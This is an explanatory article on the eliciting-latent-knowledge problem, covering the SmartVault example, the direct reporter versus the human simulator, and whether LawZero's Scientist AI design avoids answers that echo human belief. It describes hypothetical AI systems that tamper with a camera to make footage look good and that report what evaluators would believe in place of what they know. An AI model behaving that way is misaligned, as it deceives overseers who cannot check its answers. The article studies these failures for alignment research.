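# Would an AI trained to explain human statements report what it believes, or what a human would say?

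## What is the difference between reporting a belief and predicting a human's answer?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. In much of the training that shapes how AI systems answer questions, people mark answers as right or wrong, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the system until its answers get good marks. This works while the people know the right answers. Once a system knows more about a situation than its judges do, two different ways of answering can get the same marks. The system might give its own estimate of what is true, or it might predict what a person would believe and answer with that.

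Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group that Paul Christiano founded.

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly, but that people or machines infer because it helps explain what they do observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the planet Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred its existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Gottfried Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. So a variable is always latent *for someone*, and in ELK that someone is the person asking. The AI may have better instruments, or it may interpret the same data better. For example, a drone's operator can have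 the full laser-scanner feed on a screen and be unable to interpret it, while the drone's software uses the same feed to infer the shape and distance of every object nearby.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many sensors and actuators for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage it predicts the camera will record if the system carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model scores highest.

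The weakness is that people judge the footage rather than the room itself. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, so that the footage looks perfect. A search for good-looking footage would not rule out that plan, and may favor it when faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief.

Yet once the tampered camera stops showing the room, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its calculation somewhere includes that fact. This is roughly what people mean when they say that the predictor "knows" about the theft. If it does, the owner doesn't need to understand the plan. She only needs a truthful answer about whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

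(She could also install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that sensible but don't want to rely on it, partly because clever enough plans might defeat any number of cameras, and partly because something has already gone wrong if the owner needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.)

The obvious first attempt at getting answers is to add a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train the reporter on scenes they can fully follow. In these scenes a weak AI runs the vault, and if it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily enough for anyone to notice. People hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these scenes will also do so when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

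### Two ways to answer

To reason concretely about what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain fact about a situation, such as whether a thief is inside, whether the camera works, or what the footage shows. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node also has a rule that gives the probability of each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, the rules assign a probability to every possible combination of values.

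Running the net forwards is easy. You start at the top, pick values, and follow the arrows down. Inference here means running it backwards, which is harder and more useful. You fix the nodes you have observed, such as the footage, rule out every story that contradicts them, and work out how probable each remaining story is. The people involved think a trustworthy training method should not fail in such a simple case, though none of them thinks a real neural network is this tidy.

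The human labeller also has a Bayes net, but its nodes differ from the predictor's. She might have one node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The two reporters differ in how they translate the predictor's net into hers.

A **direct reporter**, which the ELK report calls the direct translator, maps the predictor's variables onto the human's concepts. To find the diamond, it identifies which points in space the diamond occupies, then answers with the labeller's option that covers those points.

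A **human simulator** takes much less from the predictor. It uses the footage, including the predicted part, and the sequence of actions. It reasons from these as the human would and answers with what the human would conclude.

In an easy case, a thief walks in and falls through a trapdoor, and the footage shows all of this with the diamond untouched on its pedestal. The direct reporter finds the diamond at the pedestal's position in the predictor's net and answers "yes". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and also answers "yes". If the thief had walked off with the diamond in plain view, both would have answered "no".

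In the tampered case, suppose that before watching, the labeller gives 89.9% to nobody stealing the diamond, 10% to a theft in plain view, and 0.1% to a theft hidden by a flawless fake picture. She can't understand the sequence of actions, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Then she sees footage of a diamond on a pedestal, which rules out the theft in plain view. The probability that the diamond is there is now 0.899/0.900, or about 99.9%. Her reasoning is sound, but the predictor can follow the actions and assigns, say, 99% to a theft hidden by a fake picture. When asked whether the diamond is there, the direct reporter translates the predictor's belief and answers "no", while the human simulator repeats the labeller's calculation and answers "yes".

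The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for proposed solutions, reduces the same comparison to two worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one world and gone in the other, where a hacked camera hides its absence. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, while the direct reporter can tell them apart.

Christiano had been circling this distinction in blog posts earlier in 2021. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* he imagines an AI that buys a stock because it expects a merger. He wants it to tell him about the merger, and he hopes that honest answering is a natural thing for a system to learn. His worry is that predicting how a human would answer is a natural thing to learn as well. A later post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, puts the two policies into symbols.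 Write *q* for the question, *ω* for the observations, *P* for the human's probabilities over states of the world *s*, and *P′* for the AI's probabilities over states *s′* in its own model. Then

- HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *ω*))
- IntendedAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P′*(*s′* | *ω*)))

where *c* is a map that carries each state in the AI's model to the matching state in the human's. His test case is a cat in a room, against a hacked camera that shows a cat. The map *c* sends the real cat to "real cat" and the hacked camera to "hacked camera". Going by way of the footage sends both to "real cat". Most of the difficulty is packed into *c*, because training somehow has to find it, and HumanAnswer gets by without it.

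### Why good marks leave the choice open

Training lowers the *loss*, which measures how far a system's answers are from the labels. On scenes that the labellers understand fully, the direct reporter and the human simulator give the same answers and so have the same loss. The labels therefore give no signal about which reporter to build to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss. Christiano and colleagues write, "It's not obvious which one gradient descent would find." Adding more scenes of the same kind doesn't help, because the two reporters agree on any scene that a person can label correctly from the footage. The outcome has to depend on something other than the labels, such as which reporter is simpler or faster to compute, and much of the ELK report examines penalties that might favour the direct reporter.

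Friedl and colleagues have since proved this as a theorem. In one of their examples, a system learns to sort code into correct and faulty from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" fit the data equally well, and their answers differ only on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to spot. The theorem covers any evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions. If the training method does not favor any one of the systems that do as well as possible in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator.

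The "may" is important because the theorem rules out a guarantee but gives no probability that things will go badly. It also assumes indifference, which real training methods don't obviously satisfy, since gradient descent favours some solutions over others and developers can inspect a network's internals as well as its answers. The theorem does show that no amount of correct feedback on behaviour can by itself make honesty certain.

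All of this assumed perfect labels. When labels are imperfect, the human simulator can score better in training than the direct reporter. Suppose that people label 10,000 scenes and are fooled by a fake picture in five of them. The direct reporter correctly answers that the diamond is gone in those five, and training penalises it each time. The human simulator gives the labellers' wrong answers and gets a perfect score. This is why Christiano and colleagues call it "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". Random labelling errors don't give the simulator this advantage, because neither reporter can predict them. Systematic errors do, because they follow from what the labeller saw and how she reasons. For systematic errors, Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result: if the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, then every system that does as well as possible under all conditions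 is a simulator of the evaluator.

ARC nonetheless treated bad labels as the lesser problem. Developers could reduce labelling errors in fairly ordinary ways. They could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, have a second AI point out how the labeller might have been fooled, or recheck the few labels that most affect the result. Getting a billion labels with no mistakes would require an error rate below one in a billion, but training a reporter on only 10,000 labels would allow a much higher rate. ARC set the matter aside mainly because training can produce the human simulator even when the labels are perfect. ARC argues that a method that favoured the direct reporter on perfect labels would also work with some small number of bad ones. That seems right, though nobody can say how small that number is until someone has such a method.

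### What counts as a failure

An AI can give a false answer while still reporting what it believes. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. If a thief is good enough to fool the predictor too, the direct reporter will answer that the diamond is safe. That answer is false but honest, so it isn't a failure by ELK's standard.

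For Christiano and colleagues, a training method fails when the resulting model gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a question it understands, while knowing that the answer is wrong. Each condition is easy to check in the vault example. A predictor that can forecast how people use phrases like "still in the room" understands the question. If someone has taken the diamond and left a fake, "it's still there" is plainly false. They set aside ambiguous cases, such as a diamond replaced atom by atom with fresh carbon over many years. The predictor knows about the swap in the sense that some feature of its calculation tracks it and improves its forecasts of the footage.

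"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't formally define knowledge and leaves disputed cases to human judgement. The lack of a definition matters little so far, because the human simulator fails in cases that nobody would dispute. If the footage would fool a person, the simulator answers wrongly, even when the question is simple and the predictor understands the scene well.

The SmartVault's reporter learns from human labels that training treats as correct answers. Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, would instead learn from records of who said what. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this partly mitigates the ELK problem, but concede that it "is not fully resolved". The AI would learn to treat human statements as assertions that need explaining, with the truth of each claim as a latent variable.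 When asked about that variable, it might report its own estimate of what is true. But it might also be able to fit the same records just as well, and perhaps more easily, by answering with what a human would believe.

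## How would a system be trained to treat statements as assertions?

In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and twelve co-authors proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain what it observes and answer questions, but have no goals of its own. Later that year, in a conference talk titled *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio described a way of preparing the training data that he called "truthification" because it turns text that may be false into statements that are all true. He and his colleagues now call it contextualization. In their 2026 paper, a neural network called the Predictor learns from these statements with help from a second model, the Explainer.

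### From raw text to records

The system would be trained on the same text that companies already use to train language models. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues see two problems with training on this text directly. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals through language. A lot of what people write is also false. The proposed remedy starts from the fact that even when a statement is false, it is true that someone made it. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but it is true that he wrote it.

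Contextualization rewrites the text so that the dataset holds only true statements. Every record has to be a sentence that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither, and Bengio and colleagues also exclude "Red is the best color" because it expresses a taste. Adding the speaker fixes both, since "Yoshua said hello" and "Yoshua prefers red" are each either true or false.

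A record then takes one of two forms. A *factual observation* gives a measured value, the output of an executed program, or a proven statement. It is written in factual syntax, wording reserved for statements about the world itself. A *communication act* records that a named source said something, along with where and when, and leaves open whether the source was right. Records are communication acts by default, including tweets and, in Bengio's talk, claims in scientific papers. A published theory therefore enters the data as something scientists wrote, which the system can doubt.

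The proposal depends on a second use of factual syntax, which is to express hypotheses whose truth nobody has recorded. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of someone claiming that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The dataset records only that this person made the claim. The claim itself, written in factual syntax, is a latent variable whose probability the system has to estimate.

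One might object that sorting text this way takes sides in a philosophical dispute. Some philosophers think "torture is wrong" is true or false, while others think it expresses an attitude and is neither. Bengio and colleagues answer that both camps can agree on whether a given person said it, so the record of who said what doesn't depend on which camp is right. This doesn't explain how to interpret a factual query about whether torture is wrong, however, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value.

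The boundary between the two forms is less sharp than the definitions suggest. By definition, a factual observation needs a measurement, a computation or a proof. Yet Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as their example of a verified fact, and LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements. Scientists inferred both from many measurements rather than measuring them directly. In the paper, the designers of the pipeline decide which inferences are secure enough to count as facts. This matters for ELK because if all the designers believed something false and admitted it as a fact, the Predictor would learn to affirm it in factual syntax, much as the SmartVault's reporter learns from a wrong label.

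### What the Predictor should compute

The Predictor, written *Q*, takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and outputs *Q*(*y* | *x*), its probability that *y* is true given *x*. In LawZero's example, the query is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

The number it should output is the Bayesian posterior,

*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*)

where *Dₙ* is the dataset of *n* records and *P₀* is the prior, the probabilities before anyone looks at the data. The prior ranges over causal models, which are something like computer programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours shorter programs. Conditioning on the records then shifts probability towards the models that made those records likely, and *Pₙ* answers a question according to what the favoured models imply.

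Such an answer can still be wrong if the data are limited or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call it honest because it depends only on the prior and the evidence, not on what happens after someone hears it. Nobody can calculate *Pₙ* exactly for this kind of dataset, so *Q* can only approximate it.

### What the Explainer adds

The Predictor can answer a query in one pass. A slower method also uses the Explainer, which proposes a few latent statements in ordinary language that might help explain or answer the query, sometimes with a diagram of which statements depend on which. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the final answer averages over the possibilities.

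In mathematics, a latent statement might be a sketch of a proof. Suppose the Predictor initially gives a conjecture a probability of 0.5. The Explainer then proposes a sketch, and the Predictor gives it a 0.8 probability of being sound. If the sketch is sound, the conjecture's probability is 1, and if it isn't, the probability stays at 0.5. The averaged answer is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Fornasiere and colleagues call these two parts the "generator" and the "estimator", and they don't require the generator to be trustworthy. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. Any honesty in the design therefore has to come from the Predictor.

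The Explainer's proposals are mostly unrestricted. But under Requirement 4.6 of the paper, whenever a query involves someone asserting a claim, the latent statements must include the claim itself, in factual syntax. For example, if a record states that an author wrote X, "X is true" must be among the candidate explanations.

The reason for the requirement is that very little text qualifies as a factual observation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Bengio pointed out that the data on human psychology, history, society or what people want usually consists only of communication acts, which often contradict each other. Without the requirement, the Predictor could complete its training without ever having to assign a probability to a factual statement about such topics. Users would then be asking it questions in a form that had barely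 appeared in its training. The requirement makes the Predictor assign a probability to a claim each time it processes a record of somebody making that claim.

### One record from start to finish

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ explains falling objects without gravity by claiming that the ground rises to meet them. The stored record contains the source (the FAQ), the date (2025), and the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The whole record is labeled true because the FAQ did contain those words, but the sentence about the Earth is not assigned a truth value.

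When training reaches this record, the Explainer must supply that sentence as a latent statement. Call it *c*, and call the record *r*. The Explainer can add other latent statements, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Bengio suggests some for a similar case: the speakers form a group, and they hold false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons. With *c* as the only latent statement, the Predictor's probability for the record is

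*Q*(*r*) = *Q*(*c*) × *Q*(*r* | *c*) + *Q*(not *c*) × *Q*(*r* | not *c*)

The record is in the data, so training should raise *Q*(*r*). Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a loss, but any loss that falls as *Q*(*r*) rises will change *Q*(*c*) in proportion to *Q*(*r* | *c*) − *Q*(*r* | not *c*). This difference is how much more likely the record is if the claim is true than if it is false. The society would publish its doctrine either way, so both probabilities might be 0.9, in which case the difference is zero and the record doesn't change *Q*(*c*). For a careful surveyor's report of a mountain's height, the two might be 0.9 and 0.01, and then the record raises *Q*(*c*) strongly. Records include their source and venue partly so that the Predictor can learn such differences in reliability.

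So it takes the rest of the data, not just the FAQ, to make the claim improbable. For instance, gravimeters read about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 near the poles, whereas a slab of ground accelerating upward at one rate would give the same reading everywhere. If such readings are a thousand times more likely when *c* is false, they cut the odds of *c* by a factor of a thousand.

The gradient from this record updates the Predictor's parameters. The same network produces *Q*(*c*), *Q*(*r* | *c*) and *Q*(*r* | not *c*), so a single record can change both the Predictor's estimate of whether the claim is true and its model of the people who make it. The Explainer also learns during training, though Bengio and colleagues give no loss for it.

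But the equation has no term for truth. *Q*(*c*) affects the loss only by helping to predict records. If *Q*(*c*) instead tracked whether people in the speaker's circle believe *c*, and predicted the records equally well, this part of training would not penalize it. Bengio and colleagues accept that writing a latent statement in factual syntax doesn't guarantee that it means what it seems to mean. They rely on semantic anchoring, the claim that the statement must keep its ordinary meaning to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictory reports all at once.

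After training, a user can ask about the Flat Earth record in two ways. The system should assign a probability near zero to the query in factual syntax that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and near one to the query in communication-act syntax that the society's FAQ said so in 2025. The system can therefore still predict what a person would say, and will do so when asked. The hope is that these predictions don't influence its answers to factual queries. Fornasiere and colleagues would allow public users to query the system only in "fact mode".

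(An answer also has to pass a check before it leaves the system. Ordinary program code, which the paper calls the Scaffold, has the Predictor estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of some specified harm. If the rise is too large, the Scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, the Predictor gives a recipe for a deadly toxin a 55% chance of working, and the Scaffold withholds that number.)

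The Flat Earth record illustrates the mechanism well, but it is an easy case because most people reject the claim. A Predictor that answered factual queries with what an educated person believes would also give it a probability near zero. Bengio and colleagues propose tests with pairs of queries that differ only in syntax. A pair like the one above would show whether the Predictor distinguishes a claim being true from one group saying it. To test whether it also distinguishes truth from what nearly everyone believes, testers would somehow need to know the truth about claims that nearly everyone gets wrong. The SmartVault's owner faces the same difficulty when her camera has been tampered with.

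### How next-token training differs

In the first stage of its training, an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. If that text includes the Flat Earth FAQ, training raises the probability of "upward" after "The Earth is constantly accelerating", and each further copy of the FAQ raises it more. The model's probabilities are about how a text will continue, and no step in training checks whether the Earth is accelerating upward. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A language model trained on it would tend to repeat the claim, and every copy would make the problem harder to fix afterwards. The Scientist AI would instead treat the copies as evidence about the people who wrote them.

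This contrast is slightly overstated, since ordinary text also contains attributions, and a language model can learn from them. But they appear only where an author happened to write one. Contextualization would add them everywhere, and Requirement 4.6 adds a question about whether the claim is true, which is absent from next-token training.

Unlike language models, the Scientist AI has no second stage of training in which developers reward the responses that people like. Its training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. This condition also supports the paper's separate safety theorem.

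Bengio and colleagues argue that their format loses none of a language model's predictive ability. Given the opening of a text and a possible next token, the statement "this text continues in one of the ways that begin with that token" is either true or false. The Predictor can therefore assign it a probability, which is exactly the next-token probability. This argument is theoretical, and they haven't tested it. One drawback is that a Predictor good enough to do this models human speech as well as a language model does, so its parameters already contain most of what a human simulator would need.

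### What the paper leaves open

Bengio and colleagues specify what the output of contextualization must look like, but give no algorithm for producing it. A real algorithm would have to handle plenty of text that is harder to convert than the FAQ. To satisfy Requirement 4.6 for "we told you it wouldn't hold", the algorithm would have to work out what "it" refers to and restate the claim so that it stands alone. It would also need a policy for sarcasm and fiction. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors, which they would handle by checking data quality and having the system abstain more often.

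The training objective, *J*, also still lacks a formula that someone could run. They define it by its minimum, with *J*(*Pₙ*) = 0 and *J*(*Q*) > 0 for every other *Q*. They want it to average the losses on individual queries and give real weight to queries about harm. They also sketch a version with two terms, one for learning explanations from the records and one for carrying them over to questions about the future, with no gradient flowing back.

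The condition on *J* is demanding because it covers every query in the family that the Predictor has to answer, including queries about latent statements that nobody has observed. A loss computed only from the observed records couldn't meet it, because it would give a perfect score to a Predictor that matches *Pₙ* on everything people have said but answers factual queries as a human simulator. So *J* has to judge the latent answers as well. The paper's rough proposal is that *J* should penalise inconsistent probabilities, such as confidence in a conclusion that the stated explanation doesn't support. However, a human simulator's answers might also be quite consistent. Whoever writes down *J* will have to deal with that possibility, which looks like a large part of the original ELK problem.

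Bengio seems willing to start before all this is settled. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, suggested a "scrappy" early version in which existing language models label who said what and also list facts that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. He added that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to such a system, since it wouldn't meet all the conditions. He also mentioned fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, as a cheap way to show results on a small scale. In the full design the Predictor doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, but Bengio and colleagues say that fine-tuning experiments could still provide evidence. The list of facts raises a worry about human simulation, though, because choosing facts by near-universal agreement would teach the Predictor that factual syntax goes with what people believe.

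LawZero doesn't appear to have released a prototype or any code. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed three papers but no prototype or code. This is weak evidence, because the page also left out the 2026 theory paper. The only experimental paper listed tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, and doesn't involve a Scientist AI. Funding has become less of an obstacle. LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to CAD $300 million. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (10 November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's actions would cause harm.

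## Why might explaining assertions produce truthful answers?

In the SmartVault, people train a separate reporter on their own answers, but the Scientist AI has none. If a guard writes in the log that the diamond is in the vault, his entry joins the data as a communication act, and the claim isn't labeled true just because he wrote it. The Predictor has to explain why he wrote it.

LawZero adds that the Predictor would have no incentive to tell people what they want to hear. But fitting the records could produce a human simulator even without that incentive.

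In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio pointed out a second difference from ELK. ELK starts from a network whose latent variables have no names. In an ordinary probabilistic model, a variable gets its meaning from labelled examples, and without them even a perfect fit to the data doesn't settle what the variable means. You could swap "true" and "false" for a hidden node, adjust the rules that involve it, and the model would predict the same data. In the Scientist AI, each latent variable that users can ask about is a sentence. The vault's owner could ask for the probability of a sentence about her diamond instead of searching the network for whatever tracks it. She would still need to know whether the sentence has its ordinary meaning in the Predictor.

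Bengio and colleagues give four arguments that training an AI to explain human statements would produce truthful answers, but prove none of them. They reserve the labels Theorem, Proposition and Corollary for results that follow deductively, and use Claim, Argument and Assumption for informal content. Two of the arguments support numbered assumptions that experiments would have to confirm, which they call "empirical adequacy premises". A third appears in a remark, and the last rests on definitions and requirements.

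### Facts come before statements

People often say that it is snowing because it is snowing. Bengio and colleagues generalise this into Assumption 4.10, which they call factual latent dominance. They assume that, with enough data, the causal models with most of the posterior probability will typically include factual latent variables that play a central part in explaining the records. These models may also include variables for who said what, but usually further down the causal chain.

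One reason they give is that a single fact can explain many statements. Suppose ten independent sources discuss whether compound C is toxic. Let *c* be the claim that it is, and *r₁* to *r₁₀* the records of what they wrote. A model with a variable for the fact can use

*P*(*r₁*, …, *r₁₀*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*r₁* | *c*) × … × *P*(*r₁₀* | *c*)

where the sum runs over *c* being true and *c* being false. This takes ten links, one from the fact to each source. A model without any common cause has to account for the sources' agreement some other way, and there are 45 pairs of sources that might need a link. An eleventh source adds one link to the first model and up to ten to the second.

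The other reason is that facts constrain each other much more than assertions do. One chemist can call compound C toxic while another calls it harmless, and the data can contain accurate records of what both said. But if the compound is toxic, cells exposed to enough of it should die, and a factory that leaks it should have sick workers. Evidence about any of these facts changes the probability of the rest, so a model that reasons through facts can use evidence from one part of the data to predict records in another.

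Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this rests on "an assumption about how the world works". He thinks reasoning about what is true, even under uncertainty, gives a strong advantage in prediction, so training should favour latent variables that represent the system's real beliefs.

However, the wording of Assumption 4.10 leaves a gap. It defines factual variables as properties of the world other than communication acts, which in the paper include people's mental states. A model could therefore explain every record by what the speakers believe, have no variable for whether they are right, and still satisfy the assumption. Bengio and colleagues would answer that beliefs also have causes, usually in the world, so a good explanation has to include those causes. A small numerical model can test whether it always has to.

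The phrase "with enough data" also matters. Thousands of records cover the boiling point of water, but perhaps only a guard's log and some footage cover one diamond on one night, so a single fact about the diamond has few records to unify. The design partly addresses this by requiring that future events share their causal mechanisms with past ones. The Predictor would have learned from other records how cameras fail and how thieves behave, and could apply this to the vault. That might let it work out what happened to the diamond, but it doesn't by itself settle what the sentence about the diamond has come to mean.

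### What a wrong meaning would cost

Remark 4.7 of the July paper sets out the argument about meaning, called semantic anchoring. In an earlier version, from their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed that reusing words across many contexts would anchor the meanings of the variables. The July paper adds that a deviant meaning would incur a penalty.

The same words name a latent fact and the content of what people claim. "Compound C is toxic" might appear as a hypothesis, in a chemist's article, inside a manufacturer's denial, and in translation on a Portuguese safety sheet. Bengio and colleagues expect that the most effective way to compress the data is to learn one shared representation for all these uses. A hidden meaning that differs from the ordinary one would make the description longer, and would have to offset the extra length by explaining the records better.

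The paper puts no numbers on this penalty, but its suggested prior makes it easy to illustrate. Suppose each extra bit in a program halves its prior probability. If the sentence came to mean that the compound is toxic except when the text is in Portuguese, and the exception took 20 bits to write, the prior probability would fall by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. To make up for this, the deviant reading would have to make the records a million times more likely, but the Portuguese hospital reports would probably count against it.

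That rules out arbitrary exceptions. The deviation that matters for ELK is less arbitrary. In it, the sentence would come to mean "people believe that compound C is toxic". Paraphrases and translations do little to rule out this reading, since people who believe a sentence in English generally believe its French translation too. Measurements and contradictions do more, which is presumably why Remark 4.7 also lists them.

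In 1980, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found a bacterium in patients' stomachs, and by the late 1990s antibiotics were a standard treatment. If "bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" meant "doctors believe that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers", it would have been false in 1980 and true in 2000. But stomach tissue samples taken before the discovery already contained the bacteria. Interpreting the statement as a claim about doctors' beliefs fits the textbooks of both periods but doesn't explain those samples. The ordinary interpretation, that bacteria cause most ulcers, explains the samples, and it also explains the textbooks once the model includes when doctors found out.

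This example is about as favorable to anchoring as possible, because the measurements exist and people's beliefs eventually came to match them. But anchoring would not rule out a subtler deviation, in which the sentence means "a careful person with access to all these records would conclude that bacteria cause most ulcers". That reading also accounts for the tissue samples, and it differs from the truth only where the records would mislead a careful person. Remark 4.7 gives no estimate of whether it would take more bits than the plain meaning.

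The argument is worded as an expectation ("We expect"). It also depends on Requirement 3.16, which says that the dataset must eventually contain all the information about the causal model that observable variables could provide. Nobody has shown that a real dataset meets this requirement.

### One language for facts and claims

Most questions people would want to ask are about things that nobody has recorded. In his November 2025 talk, Bengio explained why he thinks statements about those things would still have the right meaning to the Scientist AI. It names observed and latent variables in the same natural language, and new sentences get their meaning from familiar parts. For example, nobody has observed whether it rains in Montreal on 1 January 2030, but "rains", "Montreal" and dates all occur in statements with known truth values. The AI has to rely on familiar parts because there are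 far too many possible variables to give it an example of each. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and even if nearly all are nonsense, no dataset could include examples of the rest.

Existing language models lend the shared-language argument some support, since they handle sentences they have never seen. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor which approximates its target well would be similarly competent, but they concede that competence with language doesn't guarantee that a latent statement refers to what it should. A system might understand "the diamond is in the vault" and still use it as a latent statement to track what people would say about the diamond, rather than where the diamond is. The argument therefore depends on anchoring to fix the meanings that the shared language then extends to new sentences.

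The conclusion, stated in the paper as Assumption 4.11, is that with enough contextualized data and computation, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage* of the kinds of statement that matter. That is, it won't confidently rule out the reading people intend unless the data logically warrant doing so. If a sentence remains ambiguous, the ambiguity should show up as uncertainty in the answer.

In the tampered vault from earlier, the predictor gives about a 1% chance that the diamond is there, while a person who sees the footage would say 99.9%. Suppose the Scientist AI can't decide whether the query is about the diamond or about what a person would think, and gives each reading half the weight. It would answer 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.999, or about 50%. That is too high, but low enough that the owner would go and check the vault. So semantic coverage would be quite valuable even if anchoring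 worked imperfectly.

But a human simulator answers 99.9% because it gives the intended reading no weight, so it lacks semantic coverage by definition. Assuming coverage therefore means assuming that training hasn't produced a confident human simulator, which is most of what the argument was supposed to establish. The paper's later claim that the Predictor is accurate relies on the coverage premise, which comes directly from Assumption 4.11.

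In their reply to the ELK objection, Bengio and colleagues also cite a formal result, Proposition 4.16, as support for the ability to handle unfamiliar queries. Its proof assumes an objective *J* that only the Bayesian posterior minimises. It covers observable statements whose truth one could deduce from the data, and the paper notes that most statements can't be deduced this way. The proof doesn't discuss how sentences get their meanings.

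A shared language isn't enough on its own. When Friedl and colleagues proved that correct feedback can still produce a simulator of the evaluator, they assumed that the developers and the AI agree on the variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They write that their results apply to non-agentic systems like the Scientist AI as well. (One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is also a co-author of the Scientist AI paper.)

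The theorem also assumes indifference between the systems that do best in training. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring that *J* have a single best Predictor, so the theorem doesn't refute the design as specified. It would become relevant again if an actual formula for *J* scored an honest Predictor and a human simulator equally.

### A separate form for predicted speech

As Bengio told 80,000 Hours, you can ask an ordinary language model to adopt a different persona, but you still get what some person would say. The same output has to express both its knowledge of the world and its model of human speakers.

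Contextualization gives predicted speech its own syntax, so the Predictor doesn't need factual syntax to express what people would say. Beliefs also get their own sentences, which separates them further than Bengio's examples suggest. "The ground is accelerating upward", "the society's members believe that the ground is accelerating upward" and "the society's FAQ said so in 2025" are three different statements. If the Predictor used the first to mean the second, it would have two sentences for the belief and none for the physics. That would put it at a disadvantage wherever the physics helps explain other records.

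Any dataset that meets the paper's requirements keeps the two written forms separate by definition. This does not guarantee that the trained network keeps them separate internally. The paper offers only an informal argument that Requirement 4.6 "helps prevent collapse" of one form into the other by making the Predictor represent the truth of a claim separately from the fact that someone made it.

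That same requirement weakens the argument somewhat, because the system then uses statements in factual syntax to predict what people say, by proposing them as causes. This hardly matters in chemistry, where measurements also train the factual syntax directly. In history or politics, nearly all of the training for that syntax would come from assertions, so the design relies on habits learned in chemistry carrying over. If they carried over badly, the same syntax could mean "true" in one subject and "widely accepted" in another. Bengio and colleagues propose testing for this in fields where the system has met a type of statement mostly as something people said.

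### How much of ELK this solves, according to LawZero

After the November 2025 talk, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme would be hardest. He chose the meaning of the latent variables, which he said might drift. He had arguments that it shouldn't, but said he "can't completely rule out" the possibility. He suggested testing whether the latent statements mean what they would mean to a normal language model.

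Such tests would catch a Predictor that had confused toxicity with solubility. They would be much less likely to catch one that had drifted from "true" to "what people would say is true". A normal language model learned what words mean by predicting what people say, so it would agree with the drifted Predictor on most questions.

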